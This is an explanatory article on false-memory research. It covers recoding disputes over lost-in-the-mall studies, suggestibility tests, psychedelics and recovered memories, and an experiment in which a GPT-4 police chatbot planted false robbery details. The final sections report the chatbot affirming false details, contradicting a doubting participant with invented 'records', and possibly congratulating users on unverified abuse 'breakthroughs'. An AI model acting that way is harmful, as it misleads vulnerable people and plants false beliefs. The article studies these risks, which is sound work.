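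Two coders read each account separately and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for the matches that two coders would produce by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' kappa was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance would predict and 1 means that they always agreed. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, note that researchers usually want 0.8, or at least 0.7. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Such disagreements can still affect the number of false memories counted, because the boundary between no memory and a partial memory determines who is included, and 33 of the 43 false memories were partial.

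Other laboratories have used different criteria for a false memory. Some accepted a statement that the person remembered the event, while others required details beyond those in the suggestion. Scoboria and colleagues therefore collected the transcripts of 423 participants from eight published experiments and had new coders score them all by one scheme. The coders rated how far each person accepted the suggested event, how much imagery they reported, and how much detail they added beyond what the researchers had supplied. These ratings, together with any denial of remembering, placed each transcript in one of six categories.

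| Category | What the transcript had to contain | Share of 423 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust false memory | High acceptance, with at least moderate imagery and elaboration | 11.1% |
| Full false memory | Moderate acceptance, imagery and elaboration | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory | Moderate acceptance, with any imagery and elaboration | 8.5% |
| Accepted | Some acceptance, but too little else to count as a memory | 23.0% |
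| Rejected | A vivid account from someone who denied remembering the event | 10.4% |
| No memory | No acceptance of the event | 36.2% |

The three kinds of false memory add up to about 30%, which is close to the result from Ireland, although the two used different criteria for a false memory. A participant who ended the interview by denying any memory of the event could count as having a false memory in the Irish study but not in the pooled analysis.

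The pooled transcripts also give some idea of which techniques work. Of the participants asked to imagine the event, 37.3% formed a false memory, compared with 19.0% of those who were not asked. The rate was 39.6% when researchers added personal details, such as the name of a real teacher, and 24.0% when they did not. It was lower with a doctored photograph of the event (25.9%) than without one (33.6%). Scoboria and colleagues suggest that a photograph fixes how the event looked and leaves less room for imagination, though every such photograph in these studies showed a hot-air balloon ride.

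The combination most favourable to false memories was personal details and guided imagining without a photograph. Of the 89 people in this group, 46.1% formed false memories, compared with 26.3% of all other participants. Participants were not randomly assigned to these conditions across the eight experiments, and the experiments differed in other ways, so the techniques may not account for the whole gap.

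The 30% average partly reflects which experiments were published and pooled, so it is not a natural rate of human suggestibility. Some of the pooled experiments included conditions that the researchers expected to produce few false memories, which lowers the average. Publication bias may raise it, since journals are more likely to publish experiments that work. Four older studies, which reported an average of 39.5% by their own definitions, were left out because their transcripts no longer existed. An earlier review by Brewin and Andrews put the rate at no more than 15%. Scoboria and colleagues object that this review averaged results from very different procedures and treated that average as a limit on what happens outside the laboratory.

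### Why 70% became 26% to 30%

The highest well-known success rate comes from a 2015 experiment by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter, which Drouin and colleagues describe. Shaw and Porter told half of their 60 students that they had committed a crime between the ages of 11 and 14 and that the police had got involved. The interviewers used long pauses and social pressure, claimed to have evidence, and guided the students to picture the scene. Shaw and Porter reported that by the third interview, 70% of the students accused of a crime had a rich false memory of an assault or a theft.

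Kimberley Wade and two colleagues recoded the transcripts with two established schemes that separate false memories from false beliefs. They found false memories in 30% of participants with one scheme and 26% with the other. Members of the public who read the accounts judged that about 30% of the participants were remembering the event. The original figure had evidently included many students who accepted the accusation and speculated about the event or pictured it without seeming to remember it.

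The broader count is more useful for some purposes, because a suspect who has come to believe he is guilty may confess whether or not he can picture the crime. The 70% figure is misleading mainly because it is labeled "memory". Even by the lower figures, more than a quarter of those students seemed, after three interviews, to remember a crime they had not committed.

### The reanalysis that found 4%

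Murphy and colleagues published their transcripts, and Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin, two long-standing critics of such experiments, reanalyzed them in *Lost in the Mall?*. They divided the planted story into six core details and counted how many each of the 43 people coded as having a false memory had recalled. The details were the participant's age, the particular shop, getting lost for a long time, crying, the elderly woman who helped, and the return to the family.

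On average these participants explicitly recalled 1.47 of the six. People with a full false memory recalled 2.7, and nobody recalled more than four. Among participants with a full memory, 20% did not recall getting lost, and among those with a partial memory, 58% did not, so it is odd to say that these people remember getting lost in a shop.

About half of the 43 had also described a similar experience that may have been real, such as getting lost somewhere else. In Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Andrews and Brewin quote one person who said they did not really remember the suggested event and added, "But me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence". If that is true, the relative who ruled out any such event was wrong.

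They then required that a participant recall enough of the core details, say that they remembered the event, and have no similar real experience that might explain the account. Five of the 123 participants (4%) met all three requirements.

### One transcript under both standards

An invented transcript shows how the two counts can differ so much. A man writes in the survey that he does not remember getting lost. In the second interview, he says he can picture an old woman in a green coat bending down to him, and he mentions a feeling of relief. He doesn't recall losing his mother or which shop it was. He adds that he did get lost on a beach once, but that it was on another day and felt different. At the end, he says he does not remember the event but is sure it happened.

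By the standard of Murphy and colleagues, he has a partial false memory and counts towards the 35%, because a single element of memory is enough and the woman in the green coat is one.

By Andrews and Brewin's standard, he does not count towards the 4%, for three reasons. He recalls only one core detail, the woman, and it is not the central detail. The beach may have been a similar experience that really happened. He also says he does not remember the event. Any one of these could be enough to exclude him.

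Both sets of coders classified this participant correctly under their own rules. Murphy and colleagues count people who produce at least a fragment that looks like memory. Andrews and Brewin count people who recall a good part of the suggested event, say they remember it, and have no similar event to draw on. Asking different questions about the same 123 people gives several other figures.

| What the researchers counted | Share of the 123 participants |
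|---|---|
| Remembered or believed the event, by the participant's own answer | 66% |
| Full or partial memory, as coded by Murphy and colleagues | 35% |
| Remembered the event, by the participant's own answer | 14% |
| Full memory only, as coded by Murphy and colleagues | 8% |
| Met all the requirements of Andrews and Brewin | 4% |

The man in the example belongs only in the first two rows. Yet he pictures a woman who never existed. He has a false belief, and if the picture feels like a memory, he also has a false memory of a detail, though hardly of the whole event.

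### The replies

Wade, Riesthuis and colleagues, including Loftus, answered the reanalysis in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that we should expect false memories to contain pieces of real ones, because people build all memories from such material. A participant who adds a remembered shop or a real fright to the planted story still remembers something that did not happen. They add that even a low rate of false memories would matter in practice, as would any proof that suggestion can plant a memory of a new event.

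This is a good answer to the rule that excludes people with similar experiences. Andrews and Brewin themselves report that these participants clearly distinguished the real incident from the suggested one. If the man in the example can tell the beach from the shop, the beach does not explain the woman in the green coat, and the rule excludes him for the wrong reason. It is a weaker answer to the finding that many participants did not recall getting lost. Real memories have gaps too, but it is hard to call something a memory of getting lost if it doesn't include getting lost.

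Murphy and colleagues tried to identify participants whose memories of getting lost were real. Three participants said from the start that they remembered getting lost, and still said so after learning that the story was invented. Excluding them lowers the false memory rate only from 35% to 33%, but this check would miss anyone whose real memory came back during the interviews.

In most of the other experiments, the suggested event is also less likely to have really happened. A parent might not remember twenty years later that a child got lost for ten minutes, but is less likely to forget a hot-air balloon ride, and few children put slime in a teacher's desk. Most of the events in the pooled analysis are of this kind, and about 30% of participants were still judged to have false memories. The coders also required participants to accept the event, report imagery and add details, so the result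 depends less on single fragments.

Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, object to counting details at all. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary of the reply, the count gives the name of the shop the same weight as getting lost. It also includes the participant's age, which none of the people with full memories mentioned. People seldom state their age when telling a story the interviewer already knows. Counting details was not clearly more reliable either, since agreement between Andrews and Brewin's coders fell to a kappa of 0.49 for some details.

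Therefore, 4% is probably too low an estimate of how many of these people remembered getting lost, and 35% is probably too high. The participants' own figure of 14% is a better estimate, because only the participant knows whether something feels like a memory. It is still imperfect, because participants could answer only yes or no, and some may have said yes because the interviewer seemed to expect it.

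But listeners cannot observe that feeling. Murphy and colleagues gave extracts from 111 of the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors, who judged 39% of the time that the speaker was remembering the event. The jurors did not know that any of the stories might be false. Szojka and colleagues point out that a real jury would also hear cross-examination and a defence lawyer's reasons for doubt.

### From the laboratory to therapy

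Szojka and colleagues accept that researchers have repeatedly planted false memories, but they argue that the success rates can't be used to infer how many real allegations of child sexual abuse are false. The experiments depend on conditions that rarely occur together: a trusted relative seems to vouch for a complete story, the story follows several true ones, and the participant has nothing to lose by accepting it. Getting lost is also easy to imagine. When researchers suggested to children that they had once been lost and had once received an enema, far more of them came to remember getting lost. Children who have been abused are often reluctant to report it, so false denials may be a bigger obstacle to justice than false memories.

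These are strong reasons not to apply a 25% or 35% rate to children's testimony, but they are weaker for the adult patients of recovered-memory therapists. Reluctance to disclose does little to protect a patient whose therapist keeps raising the subject, and a therapist can make abuse seem plausible by presenting ordinary symptoms as signs of it. Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that a sizeable minority of American undergraduates already find it plausible that they were abused and have forgotten it. People also form false memories of negative events in the laboratory. Porter and colleagues suggested events such as a serious animal attack to 77 students, and 26% formed a complete false memory while 30% formed a partial one.

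Therapy also lasts much longer than an experiment. The Irish participants had two interviews of 20 to 30 minutes with a student they had never met, whereas JK saw his psychiatrist for years. Longer and stronger suggestion would probably plant more false beliefs, but nobody has measured the rate directly because no ethical experiment could try to convince people that a parent had abused them. Researchers debrief participants at the end of an experiment, which corrects most of the false memories and beliefs, but former patients often waited years for anyone to debrief them.

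The laboratory results may also understate the danger because they mostly measure memories rather than beliefs. In two of the pooled experiments, 116 participants rated how strongly they believed the suggested event had happened. Half gave a rating above the scale's midpoint, and 28% gave the highest rating. Their belief was about equally strong whether or not coders had found a false memory.

A false belief about the past can be enough to change what people do, even without a false memory. Macmillan's textbook chapter *26.2 Memory Construction Errors* describes an experiment in which researchers falsely suggested to Dutch students that spoiled egg salad had made them ill as children. The students ate fewer egg salad sandwiches afterwards, even four months later. Scoboria and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of similar food experiments, which found that once people believed strongly enough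 that the event had happened, remembering it made no further difference to their behaviour. Experiments with chatbots therefore need to measure belief as well as memory.

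## Who is suggestible, and what psychedelics do to suggestibility

People respond very differently to the same kind of suggestion. In the experiments that planted invented childhood events, some participants never accepted the story, while others came to describe it in detail. Therapists, police officers and chatbot developers would benefit from knowing in advance how a given person will respond. Psychologists have tests of suggestibility, but each measures a different kind of response, and a bad night's sleep or a drug can change how the same person responds.

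### Three tests of suggestibility

Gisli Gudjonsson, a psychologist who studied false confessions, designed his suggestibility scale to resemble a police interview. *You Don't See What I See*, a study of how people find meaning in images, describes the procedure. The tester reads out a short story and asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them leading questions about things the story never mentioned. In one version, thieves rob a woman on holiday, and the tester asks a leading question about whether her glasses broke in the struggle. The yield score is the number of leading questions the person goes along with. The tester then firmly tells the person that they made several errors, whether or not they did, and asks all the questions again. The shift score is the number of answers that change.

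A chatbot seldom tells users they are wrong, so yield probably better predicts how someone will respond to one. Neither score separates belief from compliance, since a person may say yes about the glasses just to end the interview.

Hypnosis scales begin with an induction, a script that invites people to relax and concentrate. The hypnotist then suggests, for instance, that people's interlocked fingers have stuck together, and those who can't pull them apart pass that item. A short German version of the Harvard Group Scale, a standard hypnosis test, has five items, all about losing control of a movement.

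*Validation of the German Version of the Creative Imagination Scale (CIS)* (Siewert, Brinkhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no hypnotic induction. People imagine ten things, such as an arm growing heavy or a finger going numb, and rate how close each came to the real experience, from 0 ("not at all the same") to 4 ("almost exactly the same"). In the study's sample of German adults with mild to moderate depressive symptoms, totals ranged from 2 to 35 out of 40, with an average of 17.6. One item is age regression, in which people imagine being a child again. Recovered-memory therapists used a similar exercise, but people who take this test know that they are imagining.

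### Is suggestibility one trait?

People who do well on one kind of reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. If suggestibility were a general trait too, someone whose fingers stuck together under hypnosis would also tend to accept the suggestion about the broken glasses.

Siewert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between the two tests that seem most alike, the imagination scale and the short hypnosis scale. Squaring that correlation shows that either score can account for about 27% of the differences in the other. An older study they cite used the full Harvard scale and found a correlation of 0.28, or about 8%.

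Tests are imperfect, and random error in either one lowers the correlation between them. A standard formula estimates what the correlation would be without that error:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

Siewert and colleagues put the reliability of the imagination scale at 0.85. If the reliability of the hypnosis scale is only 0.6, which is a pessimistic guess, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from 0.52 to 0.73, which would mean that the tests measure much the same thing. But the same correction raises the older figure of 0.28 only to 0.39, so measurement error may not be the whole explanation.

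Scores on Gudjonsson's scale have even less in common with responsiveness to hypnosis. Researchers who measured both in the same people have generally found a weak correlation or none. This makes sense, because resisting a leading question depends on remembering the story and being willing to contradict the questioner, and neither helps people imagine that their arm is heavy. Hans Eysenck and Desmond Furneaux proposed in 1945 that responding to direct suggestions about one's body and accepting a subtle hint were separate kinds of suggestibility.

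Errors on one test of false memory also hardly predicted errors on another when Lawrence Patihis and colleagues gave the same people several tests.

Suggestibility is therefore better understood as several loosely related tendencies than as one trait. Someone with a vivid imagination may still resist leading questions. A company could not identify suggestible users with a single questionnaire, and a user who scored low might still be easy to persuade on a subject they felt unsure about.

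### Age, dissociation, sleep and proneness to psychosis

Young children, especially preschoolers, give in to leading questions more often than older children and adults do. Old people also often score higher on suggestibility than younger adults, and poorer memory seems to explain much of the difference, because people who have forgotten a story can't check a question against it. But young children are not more prone to every kind of false memory. After hearing a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "awake", many people later remember hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. Young children make this mistake less often than adults, probably because they are slower to notice the theme.

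Dissociation includes experiences such as feeling detached from one's surroundings, losing track of time, or not knowing whether one did something or only imagined it. In a later version of the spilled punch bowl experiment, Hyman and Billings found that students who reported more of these experiences were more likely to form the false memory. So were students with high scores on the Creative Imagination Scale, which is some evidence that vivid imagining helps people mistake a suggested event for a memory. Dissociation has a weaker and less consistent relationship with scores on the Gudjonsson scale. Dissociation questionnaires include questions about mixing up memories and dreams, so we should expect the answers to predict false memories to some extent.

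Sleep loss is the best-tested everyday influence on suggestibility. Mark Blagrove found that sleep-deprived people scored higher on Gudjonsson's scale than rested people. In a study of the misinformation effect, Steven Frenda and colleagues found that a sleepless night made people more likely to absorb false details if they were already short of sleep when they saw the original event, but not if they saw it while rested and stayed up afterward. In another experiment by Frenda's group, 50% of sleep-deprived students signed a false admission that they had pressed a forbidden computer key, compared with 18% of rested students.

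These results apply only partly to the woman who wrote to a chatbot at one in the morning. Tiredness might make her more willing to agree that something happened at her uncle's house. But she formed her memories of the house decades ago, so the misinformation experiment is not direct evidence that one late night would make them easier to distort.

Many healthy people are somewhat prone to psychosis, a trait psychologists call schizotypy and measure with questions about unusual experiences and disorganised thinking. Studies of whether it raises suggestibility have had inconsistent results. A clearer finding, from Steffen Moritz and Todd Woodward, is that people with schizophrenia were more confident than others in their memory errors, even where they did not make many more of them. Confidence may matter more than the number of errors, since people rarely check what they feel sure of.

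### LSD and imaginative suggestion

Psychedelics are drugs such as LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and DMT (found in the Amazonian brew ayahuasca). They act largely through one type of serotonin receptor and change perception, emotion and thought. In the mid-twentieth century, psychiatrists used LSD in therapy while others explored using it for mind control, and both groups hoped it made people more open to influence.

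In a 2014 experiment, researchers gave ten healthy volunteers 40 to 80 micrograms of LSD by injection in one session and a placebo in another. The volunteers took half of the Creative Imagination Scale near the peak of the drug's effects and the other half in the placebo session. Their ratings were higher on LSD (p = 0.018, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time). If this p-value came from an ordinary two-sided paired test, the average rise was about 0.9 standard deviations of the volunteers' individual changes. That is a large effect, but with ten people the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.6 standard deviations.

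The volunteers also took a test of cued imagery, in which they pictured things in response to short prompts. LSD did not significantly raise those ratings (p = 0.11), and the researchers inferred that the drug strengthens only fairly long, detailed suggestions. They may be right, but a p-value of 0.11 from ten people is poor evidence that the drug had no effect. Suggestibility rose most in the most conscientious volunteers, an odd result that should be tested in a much larger sample.

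In a later trial, *LSD, madness and healing*, Wießner, Falchi and colleagues (2021) gave 24 healthy volunteers 50 micrograms of LSD and a placebo in random order. LSD again raised suggestibility, as measured by the imagination scale. It also raised aberrant salience, the tendency to find great significance in ordinary things, which psychiatrists associate with psychosis. People whose aberrant salience rose most also tended to have more mystical experiences and a weaker sense of self. The rise in suggestibility, however, did not correlate with any other effect of the drug. With 24 people, the trial could have missed a modest correlation, but it found no sign that people with the most dramatic trips are also the most suggestible. A companion therefore probably can't judge someone's suggestibility by how strong the trip looks.

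People can usually tell LSD from a placebo, and they rate their own experiences on the scale, so their expectations of the drug may explain some of the rise. A high score also means only that an imagined weight felt heavy, and nobody in either trial had to accept a false claim about the world or their past.

Some researchers consider this openness useful. According to *On the meaning of “plasticity” in neuroscience and mental health research*, suggestibility appears to predict who responds to psychedelic therapy, whereas patients' expectations before treatment are a poor predictor. Wießner and colleagues propose that therapists could use suggestion to encourage mystical experiences. If suggestion is part of how the treatment works, therapists can't simply remove it, and its effect will depend on what they suggest.

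### False familiarity and false memory

Memory experiments produce different results from the imagination scale. They usually distinguish recollection (retrieving details of an experience) from familiarity (the feeling of having met something before). Someone who recognises a face on a bus but can't say where they know it from has familiarity without recollection.

Doss, Mallaroni and colleagues (2024), in *Psilocybin and 2C-B at Encoding Distort Episodic Familiarity*, showed 20 volunteers negative, neutral and positive pictures while the volunteers were on psilocybin, 2C-B (another psychedelic) or a placebo. The volunteers took memory tests sober the next day. After either drug, they more often thought a new picture was familiar, especially if it was emotional. They also recollected fewer details of the pictures they had seen, though this was only a trend.

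The volunteers made these errors without anyone suggesting anything to them, and they didn't remember whole events that never happened. But people judge whether an image is a memory partly by how familiar it feels, so a drug that makes new things feel familiar removes some of their protection against a later suggestion. The experiment tested memory for things people saw while on the drug, so it can't show whether the drug also distorts memories from years before.

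Doss, Kloft and colleagues (2024) did test suggestion in another experiment, reported in *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory without impacting false memory*. The participants were 24 members of Santo Daime, a church whose members drink ayahuasca as a sacrament, and they had attended 563 ceremonies on average. They took the test sober, then again a day later with different pictures, almost three hours after drinking a dose they chose themselves.

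Each time, they studied three drawings of scenes such as a beach or a classroom, for 40 seconds each. They then read a description of each drawing, supposedly by an earlier participant, which mentioned four objects that were in it and four that were not. Finally, they said which objects they had seen in the drawings.

| Objects the participants said they had seen | Sober | On ayahuasca |
|---|---|---|
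| In the drawing, but not in the description | 66% | 72% |
| Only in the misleading description | 39% | 33% |
| In neither, but related to the scene | 27% | 27% |
| In neither, and unrelated to the scene | 6% | 5% |

Doss and colleagues predicted that ayahuasca would make people accept more of the false objects, but acceptance fell slightly. The fall could easily be due to chance. The margin of error allows a rise of at most about five percentage points, so a large increase in these people is unlikely. Their memory for real objects improved.

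The experiment had no placebo, and the sober session always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement or may have hidden a small harmful effect of the drug. People who have taken ayahuasca hundreds of times may also have learned to think clearly on it, unlike first-time users. The researchers warned everyone that the descriptions might contain mistakes, and patients rarely hear such a warning about their therapist. The result is good evidence that psychedelics don't automatically make people absorb false details, but it doesn't show what would happen to a newcomer with a trusted guide.

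### How a false insight can feel true

A person on a psychedelic may become convinced of something false even if their memory for pictures is unchanged. In an explanation McGovern and colleagues proposed in 2024, the drug first loosens the beliefs that normally keep a person's thinking in check, so unusual ideas come to mind more easily. One of these ideas arrives with a sudden feeling of insight, which the person takes as a sign that it is true. The belief can remain after the drug has worn off.

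Experiments without drugs support the idea that a feeling of insight can lead to belief. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) showed people unfinished claims such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the missing word given as an anagram ("oinliusl", for "illusion"). People then rated how true the completed claim was, from 1 to 12, and said whether solving the anagram had given them an "aha" moment. In the first sample, claims averaged 7.2 with an aha moment and 6.4 without one, although solving an anagram is no evidence that a claim is true. A second sample gave almost the same result.

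Those comparisons don't show whether insight raised belief or the reverse, since a claim that seemed true might have made the anagram more satisfying. A further experiment addressed this by randomly assigning some people to wait ten seconds between the anagram and the claim. Their average truth rating was 6.0, compared with 6.9 for people who saw both together. The feeling of insight apparently raised belief only briefly.

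Insights can also be wrong, and experimenters can induce wrong ones. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) had 150 students study lists of related words, such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and then solve anagrams, including one that looked like "gardener" but was a scramble of "endanger". On 37% of such trials, students gave a wrong answer and reported an aha moment, compared with 7% to 9% for other anagrams. They rated false insights almost as strong as correct ones (5.8 versus 6.1 on a ten-point scale). Students who had more false insights also falsely remembered slightly more of the planted words, but the correlation was only 0.18, so false insight and false memory are largely separate problems.

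The boost in these experiments was less than one point and vanished within ten seconds, so it can't explain a lasting conviction, formed on a psychedelic trip, that one's mother was cruel. For McGovern and colleagues' theory to hold, insights must be far stronger on a drug, or people must keep returning to them. There is some reason to expect stronger insights. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* (Kangaslampi, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) describes the "noetic quality" of psychedelic experiences, a sense of knowledge that seems undeniable at the time. Something similar can happen in psychosis. Laukkonen and colleagues quote the philosopher Rob Sips, who described an "accelerating stream" of aha moments as his own psychosis developed.

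*Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* illustrates the problem with a woman who has a scar on her hand. During a psychedelic session, she has the insight that her mother put out a cigarette there when she was a baby. The story explains the scar, but so could many accidents, and her mother, the one person who might know, is dead. If her guide has told her beforehand that the drug reveals the truth, she has even less reason to doubt the story. *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, a paper on how psychedelics loosen beliefs, suggests treating such experiences as "psychologically real" because they fill a gap in a person's explanation of their life. That may be a kind way to talk to her during the session, but it won't help her decide whether her mother burned her.

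### Recovered memories under psychedelics

Early LSD therapists thought the drug could unlock repressed memories. In The Microdose's *Do psychedelics create false memories?*, the psychologist Samuli Kangaslampi says they regarded recall of past events as one of its main effects. The psychiatrist who injected JK with a barbiturate had a similar hope for that drug. But *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* (Kangaslampi and Lietz, 2025) points out that some LSD patients also seemed to relive their own births or past lives. The vividness of a scene was therefore never a reliable sign that it had happened.

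Kangaslampi and Lietz found no evidence that psychedelics make personal memories more accurate or easier to recall. In a small study, psilocybin made positive memories feel more vivid. In another, people on LSD mentally travelled back to their past less than usual.

Patients in modern research still report recovered memories. *Prevalence and therapeutic impact of adverse life event reexperiencing under ceremonial ayahuasca* notes that in three trials of psilocybin therapy, some patients relived childhood sexual assault or other abuse, in some cases from infancy. In the survey *Post-traumatic stress disorder symptoms following psychedelic use*, 12% of participants traced their distress mainly to difficult memories that had resurfaced, particularly of childhood sexual abuse. Many of these people had not remembered the events before taking the drug, and on average they were only moderately confident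 that the memories were true. The newly recalled events dated from about age six on average, while the events that others had always remembered dated from about 17. This age difference is consistent with real memories, because early events are easier to forget, but also with false ones, because early events are harder to check and leave more for imagination to fill in.

*Evaluating the evidence for repressed memory recovery in psychedelic contexts* (Griesfeller, Kooman and colleagues, April 2026) reviewed 53 sources, most of them about LSD. It found no consistent evidence that psychedelics reliably recover repressed memories. Few of the sources defined "repressed memory". Some proposed that the drugs lower psychological defences that keep memories out of awareness, and others that they alter the brain's executive control, but neither idea had much empirical support. Several of the reviewers,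 including Otgaar and Kangaslampi, were already known as sceptics, but believers in recovery would face the same shortage of controlled experiments.

But *memory trauma and self*, an analysis of two people who attended a psilocybin retreat, concludes that the drug can help people retrieve repressed or forgotten traumatic memories. Peck and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from two patients who had psilocybin treatment for anorexia nervosa. Kangaslampi and colleagues object that Peck's team called these experiences an "emergence of previously dissociated traumatic memories" while admitting that nobody could confirm the events. The patients might have had false memories, remembered real events all along and only now seen them as traumatic, or forgotten that they had talked about the events years earlier.

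Peck's team and their critics agree that therapists should neither confirm nor dismiss an uncorroborated memory, but they disagree about what to tell patients beforehand. Peck and colleagues want to warn them, carefully, that forgotten material may emerge. Kangaslampi and colleagues would instead explain that a feeling of revealed truth is common on psychedelics and is not evidence that a memory is accurate. Kangaslampi's approach seems safer, because a patient who expects a forgotten trauma may start looking for one. But a patient who recalls a real assault without warning could find it even more frightening, and nobody has compared the two approaches.

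Kangaslampi and Lietz suggest a better test of memory itself. People would keep a diary for several weeks, writing down true, altered and false events each day. They would then take a psychedelic or a placebo, and researchers would test how well they remembered which events were true. Unlike a patient's report of childhood abuse, each answer could be checked against the diary.

### The dispute over *The Tell*

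The investor Amy Griffin brought the question to a much wider audience with her 2025 memoir *The Tell*. According to the newsletter Ecstatic Integration, she felt something was wrong despite her outwardly enviable life, and tried underground therapy with MDMA, a stimulant with some psychedelic-like effects. In the first session she recalled a man sexually abusing her when she was at school. The memory destabilised her for months, and she recovered others with a second guide's help. The newsletter also reports that she found some confirming external evidence.

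Chacruna's *The Tangled Web of Psychedelics and Memory* reports that memory experts disagree about whether such recoveries are possible. In it, the psychologist Jim Hopper explains that child sexual abuse often takes place in the dark, so a survivor may later recall a smell, a sound or a bodily sensation with no picture. This is a good reason not to reject a memory because it is fragmentary. But fragments do not show that a memory is true either, since several retractors described their first false memories as vague images and feelings too.

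Kangaslampi and colleagues cite evidence that people who try to remember things while on MDMA can produce false memories. Those experiments used material that participants had recently encountered in a laboratory, so they can't establish whether a particular memory from adolescence is false. In a case like Griffin's, neither her certainty nor the drug's reputation can establish whether the memory is true or false. It would help to know what she already suspected, what her guides said before and during the sessions, and how strong the outside evidence is.

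### Chatbots as company during a trip

Some people now take psychedelics with a chatbot instead of a human sitter, the sober companion who usually watches over a trip. *MIT Technology Review* and *Wired* both described such users in 2025. In one account, a Canadian man who had eaten a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms alone told ChatGPT that he had taken too much, and it replied that the effects would pass. That was a suggestion in the everyday sense, but it was true and probably helpful. These are individual stories, so we can't tell from them how common the practice is or how often it goes wrong.

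The risk is greater when someone asks a chatbot what an experience means. Suppose the woman with the scar types that she has just seen her mother holding a cigarette. A therapist who follows the advice of Kangaslampi and colleagues would have agreed with her beforehand not to confirm or deny such a scene. There is no such agreement with a chatbot, and if it congratulates her on a breakthrough, she can reread that interpretation in the conversation history the next day.

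No published experiment appears to have combined a psychedelic with a chatbot. It would need at least four groups, because LSD and a leading chatbot might each create some false beliefs without making each other worse. Researchers would give people LSD or a placebo, have them talk to a leading or a neutral chatbot, and compare the shares who ended up with the false belief:

extra effect of the combination = (LSD with leading chatbot − LSD with neutral chatbot) − (placebo with leading chatbot − placebo with neutral chatbot)

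If the leading chatbot raised false belief from 10% to 25% on placebo and from 10% to 50% on LSD, LSD would have added 25 percentage points to the chatbot's effect (40 − 15). Since it would be unethical to suggest to people on LSD that they had been abused, researchers could suggest something harmless, such as a childhood dislike of a particular food, and ask about belief and memory again once everyone was sober.

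## How chatbots change what people remember

Several experiments have tested whether AI can change what sober people remember. Three come from an MIT Media Lab group working with the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. In the best known, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues simulated a witness interview with 200 adults recruited online (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024).

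### The robbery experiment

Participants watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery in a supermarket. They played Pac-Man for a few minutes as a distraction, and then three-quarters of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery. Five of the questions included a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, though the robbers had come on foot. The false details in the other four were a knife, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

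The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. The control group got no questions at this stage. A second group answered questions on an online form, and a third answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each answer without comment. The fourth used a generative chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, which asked the same questions but also commented on the answers. The researchers told both chatbot groups they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

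When one participant agreed that there had been a camera by the car, the generative chatbot called the answer correct, repeated the false detail, and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. Another participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that only a small percentage of people had noticed the tattoo. That participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

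Chan and colleagues' chatbot had instructions to confirm the false details and contradict anyone who rejected them. In that respect it resembled JK's psychiatrist, who kept looking for abuse that JK could not remember. Chan and colleagues partly attribute the results to sycophancy, but a sycophantic chatbot would have gone along with the doubt about the tattoo.

After another short break, everyone answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). The researchers counted any rating above 4 for one of the five false details as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions.

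| Group | False details accepted on the day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the day of the experiment, the generative chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. People who used it accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. This figure is a share of answers, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of people. The control group's 10.8% presumably reflects guessing, and subtracting it leaves about 26 percentage points for the generative chatbot and 11 for the survey.

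There is good evidence that the false memories from the generative chatbot lasted a week, but the gap between that group and the others shrank because the other groups' false memories increased. The control group's rate nearly doubled. A likely reason is that the first memory test had asked everyone about a car, a knife and a tattoo, and a week later some people may have confused details from the questions with details of the robbery. The generative group still had significantly more false memories than the control group at that point, but its differences from the survey group (p = 0.15) and the scripted chatbot group (p = 0.10) could have been due to chance. Only the same-day results show that the generative chatbot misled people more than the survey did.

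Chan and colleagues also report that people in the generative group were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group (1.02 versus 0.475 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3). But every accepted false detail scored at least 1, so an average of 0.475 must include zeros from people who accepted none. The difference in confidence therefore partly reflects how many false details each group accepted.

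Some of the false memories may have been only false beliefs. A participant who could not picture the tattoo could still answer yes about it because a police chatbot had just said it was in the records. Participants answered questions about what they had seen but, unlike those in the lost-in-the-mall experiments, were not asked to describe it.

### What the chatbot's comments added

Comparing the four groups separates the effects of the questions, the chat format and the comments. The survey group differed from the control group only in answering the misleading questions, so the gap between them is the ordinary misinformation effect. The scripted chatbot presented the same questions in a chat window as coming from a police AI, and the rate was five points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.59). The generative chatbot added comments, and the rate rose by another ten points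 (p = 0.04).

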